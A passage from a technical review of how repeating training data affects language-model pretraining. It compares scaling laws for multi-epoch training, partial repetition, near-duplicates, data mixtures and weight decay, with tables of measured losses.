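*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* defines a repeated token's value the same way, but in its law, doubling the unique tokens per parameter lowers the ceiling R* by about 25%. The measured values show the opposite trend. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, Chai and Xiong's formula puts the half-value point at nine or ten epochs for any model size. The constants in *Bridging* put it at about 23 epochs for a 30-million-parameter model, 7 for 600 million and, by a very long extrapolation, 2 for 70 billion.

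The studies obtain the value in different ways. *Bridging* first fits a Chinchilla law to one-epoch runs. For each repeated run, it then solves that law for the amount of new text that would produce the measured loss. How much this magnifies errors depends on the slope of the data term, which is βB/D^(1+β). An error ΔL in the loss becomes an error in effective data of about

ΔD ≈ ΔL · D^(1+β) / (βB)

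which grows quickly with D. One of Chai and Xiong's runs shows the effect. A 59-million-parameter model trained twice on 25 billion tokens reached 1.0308 bits per byte, compared with 1.0296 for 50 billion new tokens. Reading the result off a curve through four one-epoch runs gives a value of 0.85 for the second epoch. Moving the measured loss by just 0.002 bits per byte puts the value anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12.

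The law in *Bridging* misses one-epoch losses by about 4% on average. For a 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens, this is about 0.12 out of a loss of 2.7. If those tokens are two epochs of 6 billion, an error of that size could put the inferred value of a repeated token anywhere from 0.4 to 2. Fitting many runs together averages out random errors but doesn't remove systematic ones. If the one-epoch law fits worse at high token counts than at low ones, inverting it makes the misfit appear as a trend in the value of repeated tokens.

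*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* acknowledges that its measure of value includes any error in the fit of the one-epoch law. That fit is also sensitive to which runs are included. Dropping the 15 worst-fitting runs out of 356, all 15 from the two smallest models, raised β from 0.30 to 0.44.

Inversion may not be the whole explanation, since on Chai and Xiong's grid it removed the upward trend but did not produce a downward one. The studies also differ in weight decay, which *Bridging* tuned for different amounts of repetition, with values up to 1.6. Strong weight decay helps most when a model trains on a small dataset for many epochs, so it could raise the value of repeats where Chai and Xiong found it lowest. Measuring one-epoch curves and repeated runs with tuned weight decay would separate the two explanations.

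For models trained with little or no weight decay, the evidence favours Chai and Xiong. They observed directly where the loss stops falling, so their turning points need no inversion. These points come later when there is more unique text per parameter.

### What linear regression explains

For linear regression, the effect of repetition can be proved. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (Lin, Wu and Bartlett, 2025) splits the error of a model trained over several passes into parts. One part comes from the model's limited size, and another shrinks with every training step, whether the example is new or repeated. A third, the variance, comes from fitting noise in the training examples. It grows with the number of steps until it reaches roughly the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. Repeats therefore work like new data while the variance is small,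 but the error can rise once the variance dominates. This explains the upturn and the role of N/U, but not the measured exponents. In the theory, the variance grows more slowly than the number of steps and then levels off, whereas the measured penalty grows at least in proportion to the extra epochs.

The theory gives weaker support to the idea that larger datasets tolerate more epochs. For one standard version of the problem, Yan and colleagues proved that the number of useful epochs grows only logarithmically with dataset size, and they attribute this growth to the constant learning rate in their proof. With a suitably decaying rate, a single pass is already close to the best possible result, so the gain from repetition has a fixed limit however large the dataset is. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) follows the training and test losses step by step, within each epoch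 and from one epoch to the next. Its equations measure how overfitting builds up across epochs, using terms for the model's sensitivity to small disturbances.

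## Whether extra compute should buy a larger model or more epochs

Training takes C = 6 × N × R × U FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters, R the number of epochs and U the number of unique tokens. If U is fixed, a developer can use twice the compute to train a model twice as large, train for twice as many epochs, or increase both by a factor of about 1.4. Muennighoff and colleagues advise putting most of the extra compute into epochs. Lovelace and colleagues advise training larger models for fewer epochs once the compute budget passes a threshold. Chai and Xiong advise increasing both at about the same rate until the loss stops improving.

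### The case for more epochs

Muennighoff's team trained 93 models on the same 100 million tokens, 34 on 400 million and 37 on 1.5 billion, varying model size and the number of epochs. For 100 million tokens, the compute-optimal model for a single epoch has about 7 million parameters. Models with 20 to 60 times as many parameters, trained for about 20 to 60 epochs, reached the lowest loss, so extra compute helped a great deal when used for both a larger model and more epochs.

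The advice to favour epochs comes from the fitted law, which discounts both repeated tokens and parameters beyond the compute-optimal size for one epoch. An added token keeps a fraction e^(−(R−1)/15.4) of its full value, where R is the number of epochs, and an added parameter keeps e^(−R_N/5.3), where R_N is the number of extra multiples of the one-epoch size. For a model six times the one-epoch size, trained for six epochs, another token is worth 72% of a new one, and another parameter only 39% of its full value. Adding 1% to either takes the same compute, so under this law more of it should go to epochs.

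The team tested this with 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs and 25 billion unique tokens. For that budget, the Chinchilla law gives a model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for about seven epochs. The data-constrained law gives a model 27% smaller, trained for nearly ten epochs, and the smaller model reached a lower loss. This is a weak test of the law because it compares one pair of runs, and the published constants predict a gain of only about 0.002 nats.

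Muennighoff and colleagues also applied the law to Galactica, which has 120 billion parameters and was trained for 4.25 epochs. The law predicts that 40 billion parameters and 12.75 epochs would have been a better use of the same compute.

### A baseline from another group's runs

Lovelace and colleagues traced this advice to the law's Chinchilla constants, which came from Hoffmann's runs. Hoffmann's and Muennighoff's groups both trained on C4, but with different tokenisers, preprocessing and code. Muennighoff's data include 29 single-epoch runs, which a Chinchilla law should describe well because they involve no repetition. With Hoffmann's constants, the law explained only 71% of the variation in those runs. It explained 99% when the constants were refitted to them, even with α and β kept equal, as in the original fit.

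When the baseline is wrong, the discounts fitted on top of it partly correct its errors:

| Baseline constants from | R², single-epoch runs, baseline alone | R², all runs, baseline alone | R², all runs, with both discounts | R*_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's C4 runs | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 5.3 |
| Muennighoff's single-epoch runs | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 3,294 |

With R*_N above 3,000, the refitted law has practically no discount on extra parameters. Only repeated tokens lose value, so the best split of compute moves towards larger models. For 25 billion unique tokens, the best model is smaller than under the Chinchilla law if we use the published law, and larger if we use the refitted one.

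The refit undermines the law behind the advice, but it doesn't explain why the smaller model did better at 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The difference at that budget may be too small to settle the question. Lovelace's four-constant law, with its C4 constants, predicts that the 8.7-billion-parameter model's loss is lower by about 0.003 nats. The two laws therefore rank the models differently, but both predict a very small difference. Their predictions differ more for Galactica, where the same constants put the loss of the actual 120-billion-parameter design about 0.06 nats below that of the 40-billion one. That prediction extrapolates far beyond the C4 data, in which the largest model had 8.7 billion parameters.

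### Larger models and fewer epochs

Under the four-constant law, the best number of epochs first rises with compute and then falls. For 500 million unique tokens and the FineWeb constants, the best split is about 110 million parameters and three epochs at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, 270 million and five epochs at 4 × 10¹⁸, 700 million and five epochs at 10¹⁹, and 2.2 billion and three epochs at 2 × 10¹⁹. The best number of epochs eventually falls because the overfitting penalty grows faster with epochs (exponent 1.68) than with model size (1.35), so once the penalty is a large part of the loss, a larger model adds less to it than another epoch does.

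Lovelace's team tested the advice by training the configuration that each law gave for three combinations of data and compute. Perplexity, the measure they reported, is e raised to the power of the loss:

| Unique tokens | FLOPs | Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250M | 5 × 10¹⁸ | Chinchilla | 280M | 12 | 25.31 | 3.23 |
| 250M | 5 × 10¹⁸ | Effective data | 500M | 7 | 23.91 | 3.17 |
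| 250M | 5 × 10¹⁸ | Penalty | 700M | 5 | 22.90 | 3.13 |
| 500M | 10¹⁹ | Chinchilla | 390M | 8 | 18.95 | 2.94 |
| 500M | 10¹⁹ | Effective data | 550M | 6 | 18.65 | 2.93 |
| 500M | 10¹⁹ | Penalty | 700M | 5 | 18.48 | 2.92 |
| 500M | 2 × 10¹⁹ | Chinchilla | 700M | 10 | 20.44 | 3.02 |
| 500M | 2 × 10¹⁹ | Effective data | 950M | 7 | 19.34 | 2.96 |
| 500M | 2 × 10¹⁹ | Penalty | 2.2B | 3 | 17.73 | 2.88 |

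The largest model with the fewest epochs had the lowest loss every time. On 500 million tokens, doubling the compute made the Chinchilla and effective-data choices worse and improved only the penalty law's choice. The 2.2-billion-parameter model was more than four times the size of any model in the repeated-data runs used to fit the penalty law, so the law extrapolated well in this case.

The effective-data rows are based on constants fitted to the FineWeb runs, where the parameter discount is negligible, so they do not test the advice that Muennighoff's team published. For the last budget in the table, the published C4 constants would have given about 270 million parameters and 25 epochs.

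The team also averaged the models' loss over 19 language tasks. The penalty law's models did best there too, but that result is less secure. At 500 million tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the 700-million-parameter model scored 1.30 bits per byte, against 1.35 and 1.36 for the other two. A second run of the same configuration scored 1.36, with nearly the same perplexity (18.52).

Other runs in the same study show that using extra compute for a larger model does not always help. With 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and 500 million tokens, the law's optimum was 5 billion parameters trained for two epochs. That model reached a perplexity of 18.2, worse than the 17.7 reached with two thirds of the compute. On 250 million tokens, a model with 3 billion parameters trained for two epochs reached 23.1, while one with 700 million parameters trained for five epochs reached 22.9 with half the compute. For 500 million tokens,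 the lowest loss the law predicts at each compute budget falls until about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and then slowly rises. Past that point, a developer may do better to leave extra compute unused unless they also strengthen regularisation.

At still higher budgets, the law favours models that are too large to train well even for one epoch. Its penalty is zero for a single epoch, so it predicts that a model of any size can train once without overfitting, and beyond roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs it favours a single pass with a very large model. But when Muennighoff and colleagues trained on 100 million tokens once, models with more than 2 billion parameters had a clearly higher loss than those with 200 million to 1 billion. The researchers suspected poor regularisation, though setting the learning rate and other hyperparameters more systematically raised the loss further.

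### Growing size and epochs together

Chai and Xiong combined a Chinchilla law fitted to their one-epoch runs with their formula for excess loss, then looked for the split between model size and epochs that gave the lowest predicted loss at each compute budget. The best split used 16 to 24 training tokens per parameter, slightly fewer than the 25 or so that the same fit gives for new text. Repeated tokens reduce loss less than new ones, which shifts the best split toward a larger model.

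If a developer holds the ratio D/N at a fixed value τ, then C = 6τN², and so

N = √(C/(6τ)) and R = τN/U

The best model size and number of epochs both grow as the square root of compute. With one billion unique tokens and τ = 20, the best split of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs is 141 million parameters and 2.8 epochs, and four times the compute doubles both. The exact split matters little up to the point where loss stops improving. Choosing the split as if every repeat were new text gives models up to a fifth smaller, trained for more epochs, and raises the loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte.

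In this fit, the loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs for half a billion tokens, and at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs for one billion. Any further compute raises the loss, however the developer divides it between parameters and epochs. This conflicts with Lovelace's tests, in which a model with 2.2 billion parameters was the best choice for half a billion tokens.

Much of the conflict comes from the range of model sizes tested. The grid behind the fit included no model above 361 million parameters and no run below five training tokens per parameter, whereas Lovelace's 2.2-billion-parameter run had 0.7. The grid therefore could not show whether a much larger model trained for a few epochs does better. Its raw measurements gave a hint that it might, because at both half a billion and 1.5 billion tokens the lowest loss came from the largest model, trained for four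 epochs.

A separate set of runs by Chai and Xiong went up to 2 billion parameters on one billion unique tokens. Grouping them by compute gives a direct test of the split. Each cell has the held-out loss in bits per byte, followed by the model size:

| FLOPs | 16 epochs | 8 epochs | 4 epochs | 2 epochs | 1 epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.078 (31M) | 1.051 (59M) | 1.032 (127M) | 1.035 (252M) | 1.095 (511M) |
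| 6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.044 (59M) | 1.018 (127M) | 1.007 (252M) | 1.028 (511M) | 1.070 (1B) |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.015 (127M) | 0.999 (252M) | 0.994 (511M) | 1.006 (1B) | 1.054 (2B) |
| 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.008 (252M) | 0.993 (511M) | 0.979 (1B) | 0.989 (2B) | – |
| 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.025 (511M) | 1.001 (1B) | 0.964 (2B) | – | – |

Four epochs had the lowest loss at every budget, so nearly all the extra compute went into model size. Loss was still falling at 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about five times the budget where the grid's fit predicted it would stop. The epoch counts double from column to column, so the true optimum could shift somewhat between them. In a finer analysis of the same runs, the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.70, faster than a square root, which leaves about C^0.30 for epochs.

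For models of this size, these measurements support Lovelace's advice over the other two: a developer whose model has already made four or five passes over the data should use extra compute to train a larger model. The runs do not show the epoch count falling as compute rises, but they may not have used enough compute to reveal it. The point at which a larger model stops helping also depends on the training recipe, and Chai and Xiong used no weight decay.

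*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* bases the choice on whether compute, data or model size limits a run. With its constants, the loss of a 600-million-parameter model trained for one epoch on 12 billion unique tokens has a size term of 0.67 nats and a data term of 0.69. Unlimited repetition could cut the data term only to 0.34, about half the size term. At that point, a larger model could reduce the loss more than further epochs could.

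Few large models have so little training text that this dispute matters. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected parameter and token counts for 257 base models. The median dense model with 10 to 100 billion parameters trained on about 210 tokens per parameter, far above the four or fewer in the runs where the advice differs most. If such a model made four passes over a quarter of that text, the excess loss under Chai and Xiong's formula would be about 0.001 bits per byte, which is less than the noise between runs. The same paper found that with 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, loss kept falling through all four epochs at every size tested. The choice between size and epochs therefore matters most for small languages and specialised fields.

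### Whether larger models tolerate fewer epochs

If larger models overfit sooner, a developer who scales up a recipe has to cut its epochs. *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (Xue, Fu and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that they do. It compared three sizes of T5, a model that learns to fill in missing words, trained for the same number of steps. Each run processed about 34 billion tokens from a dataset of 34 billion, 537 million or 134 million unique tokens, which took 1, 64 or 256 epochs. Larger models lost more from repetition. The largest, with about 2.8 billion parameters, did worse on 134 million unique tokens than a model with 0.8 billion parameters did on 537 million.

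Training the smallest model for 256 epochs cut its accuracy at filling in missing words from 64.6% to 61.7%. After further training on a reading-comprehension test, it scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for the model trained on new text. With Wikipedia in place of the web text, the score still fell, from 89.9 to 87.6.

Xue and colleagues also separated the effects of parameters and computation, which normally grow together, and found that overfitting increased with the number of stored parameters. A model that used each of its layers twice, and so had half the parameters of an ordinary model at about the same FLOPs, was harmed less by repetition. When they kept the parameters fixed and raised the FLOPs two- and fourfold by reusing layers, the harm did not clearly increase.

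The result depends largely on the experiments holding the unique text (U) fixed as the models grew. With U fixed, doubling the model doubles Chai and Xiong's z (extra epochs divided by unique tokens per parameter) and roughly doubles the harm from repetition. With U/N fixed, or with D/N and the number of epochs fixed, z hardly changes with model size. Chai and Xiong ran an experiment of each kind.

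In the runs on one billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 to 4 as the models grew, and training past that number hurt larger models more. After 32 epochs, the 2-billion-parameter model's loss was 0.50 bits per byte higher than after one epoch, while a 252-million-parameter model's loss was still 0.06 lower. But larger models gained more from the second epoch, which lowered the loss by 0.065 at 2 billion parameters and 0.046 at 127 million.

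When the unique text grew with the model, at 2.5 tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs hardly changed. On web text, twelve epochs were still better than one at every size, by 0.014 to 0.043 bits per byte. On code, twelve epochs were worse than one by 0.16 to 0.25 bits per byte.

The third experiment fixed the training tokens at 20 per parameter and drew half of them from a subset that the model saw eight times. Compared with all-new text, this raised the loss on web text by 0.032 bits per byte at 45 million parameters and by 0.022 at 1.2 billion. The increase was smaller for larger models because the embedding table makes up a smaller share of their parameters, which lowers z slightly. Muennighoff's equal-compute experiment likewise used about 20 training tokens per parameter, so four epochs give a z of about 0.6 at every size. This explains why four epochs did little harm to the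 models with 2.8, 4.2 and 8.7 billion parameters.

The laws still disagree about what happens when text grows with the model. In Lovelace's four-constant law, doubling both text and model size raises the penalty, while the benefit of each extra pass shrinks. For the models with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, its FineWeb constants give a best number of epochs of about 17 for the smallest and 5 for the largest, compared with measured values of 3.7 and 4.2. The same constants worked well on one billion unique tokens, so the error is mostly in the small models, which had only about 58 million unique tokens.

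Chai and Xiong's own formula failed in a similar way. They fitted it to runs with at least one billion unique tokens, then applied it to a 45-million-parameter model trained on 50 million tokens and a 185-million-parameter model trained on 206 million. The formula predicted that about 8 epochs would be best for the smaller model and about 6 for the larger, and that 12 would still beat one. In the measured runs, four epochs were best for both models and 12 were worse than one. A developer with a small corpus therefore can't safely take an epoch count from a law fitted to much larger corpora, even when the number of tokens per parameter is similar.

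## Repeating only part of the training data

Most real training sets repeat only some of their text. Deduplication filters miss some copies, and developers deliberately repeat their best sources, or the little text they have in a small language, while most of the data is new. Studies of partial repetition seem to disagree. Chai and Xiong found that replacing any part of the new text with repeats raises the loss, while a team at Apple found that a scarce source does best when repeated 15 to 20 times.

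### A small subset repeated many times

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models at Anthropic on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens were new and 10% came from a small subset repeated many times. They varied the size of the subset, repeating smaller subsets more often, and measured loss on held-out text that contained none of the repeated data.

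A few repeats of a large subset did little harm, and neither did a very large number of repeats of a tiny one. The damage peaked in between. For a model with 800 million parameters, the worst case was about 100 repeats of a subset equal to 0.1% of the training tokens. Its loss was then nearly as high as that of a 340-million-parameter model trained on new text only. (The paper's abstract rounds this to 400 million, or half the size.)

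Hernandez and colleagues explain the size of the damage with rough arithmetic. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, a model half that size about 2.2, and perfectly memorised text a loss of zero. If the larger model memorises the repeated 10% and does as badly as the smaller one on everything else, its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98. This is slightly below 2.0, so training favours memorising. The model can't memorise a large subset, because it lacks the capacity and sees the text too few times. A tiny subset is easy to memorise but takes up little capacity. The damage peaked where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero, which gives developers a warning sign.

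The repeat count that does the most damage falls as models grow. The team fitted power laws to the range of repeat counts that caused at least half the maximum damage, and both ends of the range fell roughly as the inverse square root of model size. Extrapolated to 200 billion parameters, the lower end is about two repeats. (The paper prints the exponents as 50 and 56, but only −0.50 and −0.56 reproduce this result.) The extrapolation assumes 100 billion training tokens, or half a token per parameter, which is far less than a model of that size would get today.

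Repeated data damaged models' ability to copy more than their general prediction. The team measured loss on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* pasted 11 times in a row, which a model can predict by copying. With 3% of tokens repeated at the most damaging rate, models did as badly on this test as models a third of their size, while their general loss matched that of a model about 15% smaller. In a one-layer model, the probability of completing "Pot" as "Potters" late in the paragraph fell from over 97% to under 4%. Induction heads, pairs of attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and continue it, also worked less well.

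### The cost in compute

Every model in that study saw the same number of tokens, so the small ones were heavily overtrained. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reused the 10% design with token budgets that grew with model size, from 5 to 80 tokens per parameter. Its models had 34 to 344 million parameters and were trained on a deduplicated web corpus.

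The loss again peaked at an intermediate repeat count, 1.0% to 4.2% above that of a run on new text. For the smallest model the peak came at about 1,400 repeats of a 50,000-token subset, and for the largest at about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens. The number of tokens per parameter hardly moved it. The fitted law is

worst repeat count ≈ 2.31 × 10¹⁰ / N^0.96

For 800 million parameters this gives 66, reasonably close to the 100 or so that Hernandez and colleagues measured.

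Chudnovsky and colleagues expressed the damage in compute by estimating how many FLOPs a run on new text would need to reach the same loss. At 20 tokens per parameter and the worst repeat count, the smallest model would have needed 81% of the compute it used, and the largest 67%. Loss falls slowly with compute, so a loss increase of about 3% wastes up to a third of the compute. The conversion relies on a three-constant law fitted to six runs, so the exact percentages are less certain than the peak itself.

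The paper's fit gives an exponent of 0.93, so the most damaging amount of repeated data grows slightly more slowly than compute, although the abstract says it grows faster. It still grows much faster than the token budget. If the trend continued, the most damaging number of repeats would be just two at about 30 billion parameters, but that is nearly 90 times the size of the largest model tested.

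A similar peak appears in linear regression when the model is given only some of the variables that determine the answer. The missing variables act as noise. Each copy of an example carries the same noise, so extra copies don't average it out as new examples would. This noise does little harm when there are few copies, because the repeated examples have little weight, or when there are many copies of very few examples, because it distorts only a small part of the model.

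### Near-duplicates

Removing exact copies may not be enough. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue that two documents with the same meaning, such as a text and its translation, act more like exact copies as models become more capable. They compared the gradients (the parameter changes that training on a document would produce) of 1,000 documents with those of altered or translated versions. In weak models, gradient similarity mostly reflected surface features such as language and capitalisation. As models became more capable, the gradients of a document and its translation became more similar.

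Their theory turns this into an effective number of documents:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ · (n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of training documents, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ is the share of a document's gradient that depends on its meaning rather than its wording. If a model trains on 100 million documents with 10 million distinct meanings, they are equivalent to 50 million independent documents at ρ = 0.1 but only about 17 million at ρ = 0.5. The same corpus is therefore equivalent to fewer independent documents for a stronger model, because more of its gradient depends on meaning.

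Larger corpora also contain more near-duplicates than small samples suggest. Kazdan and colleagues converted 192 million documents from a deduplicated corpus into vectors that represent their meaning, and measured how similar each was to its nearest neighbour. This similarity rose with corpus size along a power law up to about a million documents, and much faster beyond ten million. In a corpus of synthetic text, the faster rise began at a corpus size ten times smaller.

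The evidence that this harms training is indirect. The team could not train models large enough to treat translations as duplicates, so they used exact repeats as a stand-in, drawing documents at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Small models followed the usual scaling trend even with small pools, while larger ones fell increasingly behind it. Extrapolating from small test runs would therefore overestimate how well a large run on the same corpus will perform. The correction a · C^β / K^γ, where C is compute, predicted the losses in these runs to within about 0.8% on average. Estimating K from the vectors instead of using its true value raised the error only to 0.9%.

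### Order, concentration and source

The order in which a model sees repeated data can change its final loss, even when model size, unique tokens and training tokens stay the same. Chai and Xiong tested this with models of 59 to 511 million parameters trained on one billion unique tokens. Going through the whole dataset before repeating any of it gave the lowest loss or close to it, and shuffling the shards (the files that hold the text) on each pass changed the loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte. Repeating each shard several times in a row before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

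Back-to-back repeats also nearly removed the gap between the model's loss on text it had trained on and its loss on held-out text. Both losses were high, which suggests that the model had forgotten much of the earlier text, although developers often read a small gap as a sign that a model isn't overfitting.

Concentrating the repeats on less text also does harm, though far less. The team compared two runs with the same number of training tokens and the same amount of distinct text. In the first, half of the training tokens came from text seen twice, and in the second, a third came from text seen four times. The second run's loss was higher by 0.004 bits per byte, a small difference that held up over six paired runs on each of three sources. This is consistent with the finding that very high repeat counts do less damage, because in Chudnovsky and colleagues' fit, damage peaks at about 1,000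 repeats for a model of this size (45 million parameters).

Some kinds of text can also be repeated fewer times than others before the loss rises. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on 200 million unique tokens from each of seven sources. After 16 epochs, the loss on computer code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. The loss rose more on sources with more predictable tokens, such as code. Using one epoch count for a whole mixture may therefore repeat its code too often and its books too little.

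### Scarce text mixed with abundant text

Chai and Xiong tried nine combinations of repeat count and share of repeated tokens on web text, code and books. All nine gave worse results than new text on every source, but the harm was only about a quarter of the prediction from their formula for repeating a whole dataset, scaled by the repeated share. A developer with 50 million tokens of German, however, has no new German text to use, so the alternative to repeating the German text is training on more English.

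*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in more than 2,000 runs at Apple. The runs mixed a limited amount of target text (German, French, Swahili, mathematics, scientific papers or high-quality web pages) with general text that never repeated. The models had 101 to 805 million parameters and trained on about 100 tokens per parameter. Each target token appears r = h × D/U times, where h is the target text's share of the training tokens, D is the total number of training tokens and U is the number of unique target tokens.

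The best number of repeats, r, rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. With 50 million German tokens, that meant making German 9.5% of the training data for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter model. Larger models started to overfit after fewer repeats, but still reached a lower loss on German.

Their law applies Muennighoff's effective-data formula to the target text alone, with r in place of R and a fitted constant r₁ in place of R*. The result, T_eff, is added to the general tokens, which all count in full:

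D_eff = (1 − h) · D + τ · T_eff

L = E + A/D_eff^α + γh

L is the loss on target text, and τ is the number of general tokens that one new target token is worth. The last term is a small penalty on the target's share. A version for several model sizes adds a size term and makes the data term larger for larger models.

The law shows why so many repeats can pay. A target token seen for the r-th time is worth about τ · e^(−(r−1)/r₁) general tokens. Leaving aside the penalty, it is worth repeating until that value falls to 1, which happens at

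r = 1 + r₁ · ln τ

With r₁ = 5 and τ = 20, values chosen only for illustration, this is 16 repeats. The tenth reading of a German token is then worth 3.3 English tokens, while a new German token would be worth 20. So a repeat can be worse than new text of the same kind and still be better than anything else available. Chai and Xiong compared repeats with new text of the same kind, and Sedova and colleagues compared them with the other text available.

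Sedova and colleagues give a different reason, which is that the steady supply of new general text regularises training. They contrast their 15 to 20 repeats with the four epochs usually recommended for a single source, but this overstates the difference. Repeats stay nearly as good as new text for roughly four epochs, whereas the loss is lowest at 15 to 20, and small models trained on a single source have also done best at 15 epochs or more. Sedova and colleagues also report that overfitting set in at a similar repeat count whatever the target's share of the mixture. If general text were mainly a regulariser, a smaller target share should have delayed overfitting.

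The formula predicts much better than one that counts repeats as new. The team fitted it to the first half of each training run and tested it on the second half, giving more weight to heavily repeated runs. It explained 95% of the variation for German and 71% for the quality-filtered mixtures, compared with 78% and 14% when repeats counted as new. Predicting the largest model from smaller ones was harder. The formula explained 65% of the variation for German, compared with 59% when repeats counted as new. Its recommended mixture still wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens relative to the best mixture tested, compared with 88% when repeats counted as new. At a fixed share, the formula predicts that longer training always helps, so it cannot reproduce the rising losses in the team's runs.

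All these results are for loss on the target text, so they would not show any harm to the model's general ability. That harm was probably small here. For the 539-million-parameter model, 20 repeats is well below the worst count of about 96 from Chudnovsky and colleagues' fit, and the repeated share was 1.9% rather than 10%. The gap between 20 repeats and the worst count would shrink for larger models if the worst count keeps falling as models grow.

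### Why short test runs pick the wrong mixture

Developers usually choose a mixture by testing several in short runs. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, show why this can fail. They mixed WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles with 117 million tokens, with web text that never repeated. They then searched for the share of WikiText that gave the lowest loss on held-out WikiText. The repeat counts below follow from the best shares:

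| Training tokens | Best share, 124M model | Repeats | Best share, 1.17B model | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 234M | 100% | 2.0 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 468M | 75% | 3.0 | 70% | 2.8 |
| 935M | 60% | 4.8 | 30% | 2.4 |
| 1.87B | 45% | 7.2 | 30% | 4.8 |
| 3.74B | 35% | 11.2 | 15% | 4.8 |

A short run that trains only on WikiText repeats it just twice. The longest run would repeat it 32 times at the same 100% share, but the larger model does best with about five repeats. Five is far below the 15 to 20 repeats in Apple's runs, probably in part because this model trained on about 3 tokens per parameter rather than 100.

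The remedy is to shrink the data in proportion to the test run. A test run with a sixteenth of the tokens uses a sixteenth of the WikiText, so each share gives the same repeat count as in the full run. For the 1.17-billion-parameter model, the best share was 5% in the matched test and 15% in the full run, an error of 10 percentage points. Using the best share from an unmatched test of the same length gave an error of 85 percentage points.

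The gain is smaller against a more careful baseline, a straight line drawn through the best repeat counts from the two shortest unmatched runs. This baseline had an error of 9 points and used 19% of the full run's tokens for each mixture tested, compared with 6% for the single matched run.

A test run that matches the number of repeats but trains the same model on a sixteenth of the text has a sixteenth as many unique tokens per parameter, which raises Chai and Xiong's z and with it the harm from repetition. Such a run should therefore underestimate the best share of the scarce source. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the shortest test run did so for all five model sizes, on both WikiText and a set of medical abstracts. The method failed for the smallest model, which has 30 million parameters. That model did best with about 24 repeats of WikiText, but the shrunken set had only about 7 million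 tokens, and the test gave a share of 20% when the best was 75%.

### Quality or quantity

When the scarce data is the best part of a large corpus, a developer can loosen the filter instead of repeating data. Sedova and colleagues trained models on different quality bands of a web corpus and measured their loss on high-quality reference text. The top 1% held only 26 million tokens. The top 5% did best in runs of up to about 5 billion tokens, and the top 10% did best in longer runs. At 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 for the top 10% and 2.80 for the top 1%.

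Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, built a formula for this trade-off at ByteDance. They sorted a deduplicated web corpus into six quality bands and treated training as the accumulation of information from each:

info = Σ f_d · M_d · log D · (1 − e^(−λ·R_d / log D))

L = 3.74 · info^(−0.044)

For band d, f_d is the information per token, M_d is the number of unique tokens used, and R_d is the average number of times the model sees them. D is again the total number of training tokens, and λ depends on model size. Each repeat adds less than the one before, and a band can never contribute more than f_d · M_d · log D. The best band is therefore worth repeating until another repeat would add less than new text from a lower band.

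The team fitted the formula to 27 runs with models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, then used it to predict the results of runs with up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens. The average error was 0.15% and the largest was 0.96%. The loss here is a perplexity score derived from accuracy on five question-answering tests, so these errors are not comparable with those of laws fitted to held-out text.

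In two runs with 850-million-parameter models, one mixture repeated the top 5% of documents about 16 times and the other about 10 times. Both models did equally well early on, but the one with 16 repeats improved more slowly later and ended worse. For a 2.5-billion-parameter model, the team used the formula to choose a mixture with half its tokens from the top 5% of documents and nearly all the rest from the next 15%. This repeats the top band about 10 times and the next about 3 times. That mixture beat the four others the team trained for comparison.

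## Training methods that let a model repeat its data more often

The epoch limits in the earlier sections come from training recipes that, in most cases, used mild weight decay or none. Several changes to these recipes let a model train on the same text more times before its loss rises. Most of the changes have drawbacks when text is plentiful, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how much compute a developer has per unique token.

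### Weight decay

At each update, weight decay shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a setting λ. Lovelace and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the usual λ of 0.1 removed at most 0.002% of each weight per update and a λ of 1.0 removed up to 0.02%. Training keeps rebuilding the weights that store patterns found in many documents. It reinforces a detail found in only one document just once per epoch, so stronger decay probably erases more of that detail.

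The team trained nearly the same grid of models at four values of λ and fitted the law separately to each. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 gave the 70% cut in P, the coefficient of the one-constant penalty, and raising it to 3.0 cut P by about 97%. But raising λ also worsened the one-epoch runs, where the floor E rose from 1.84 nats to 2.05 at λ = 1.0 and 2.79 at λ = 3.0.

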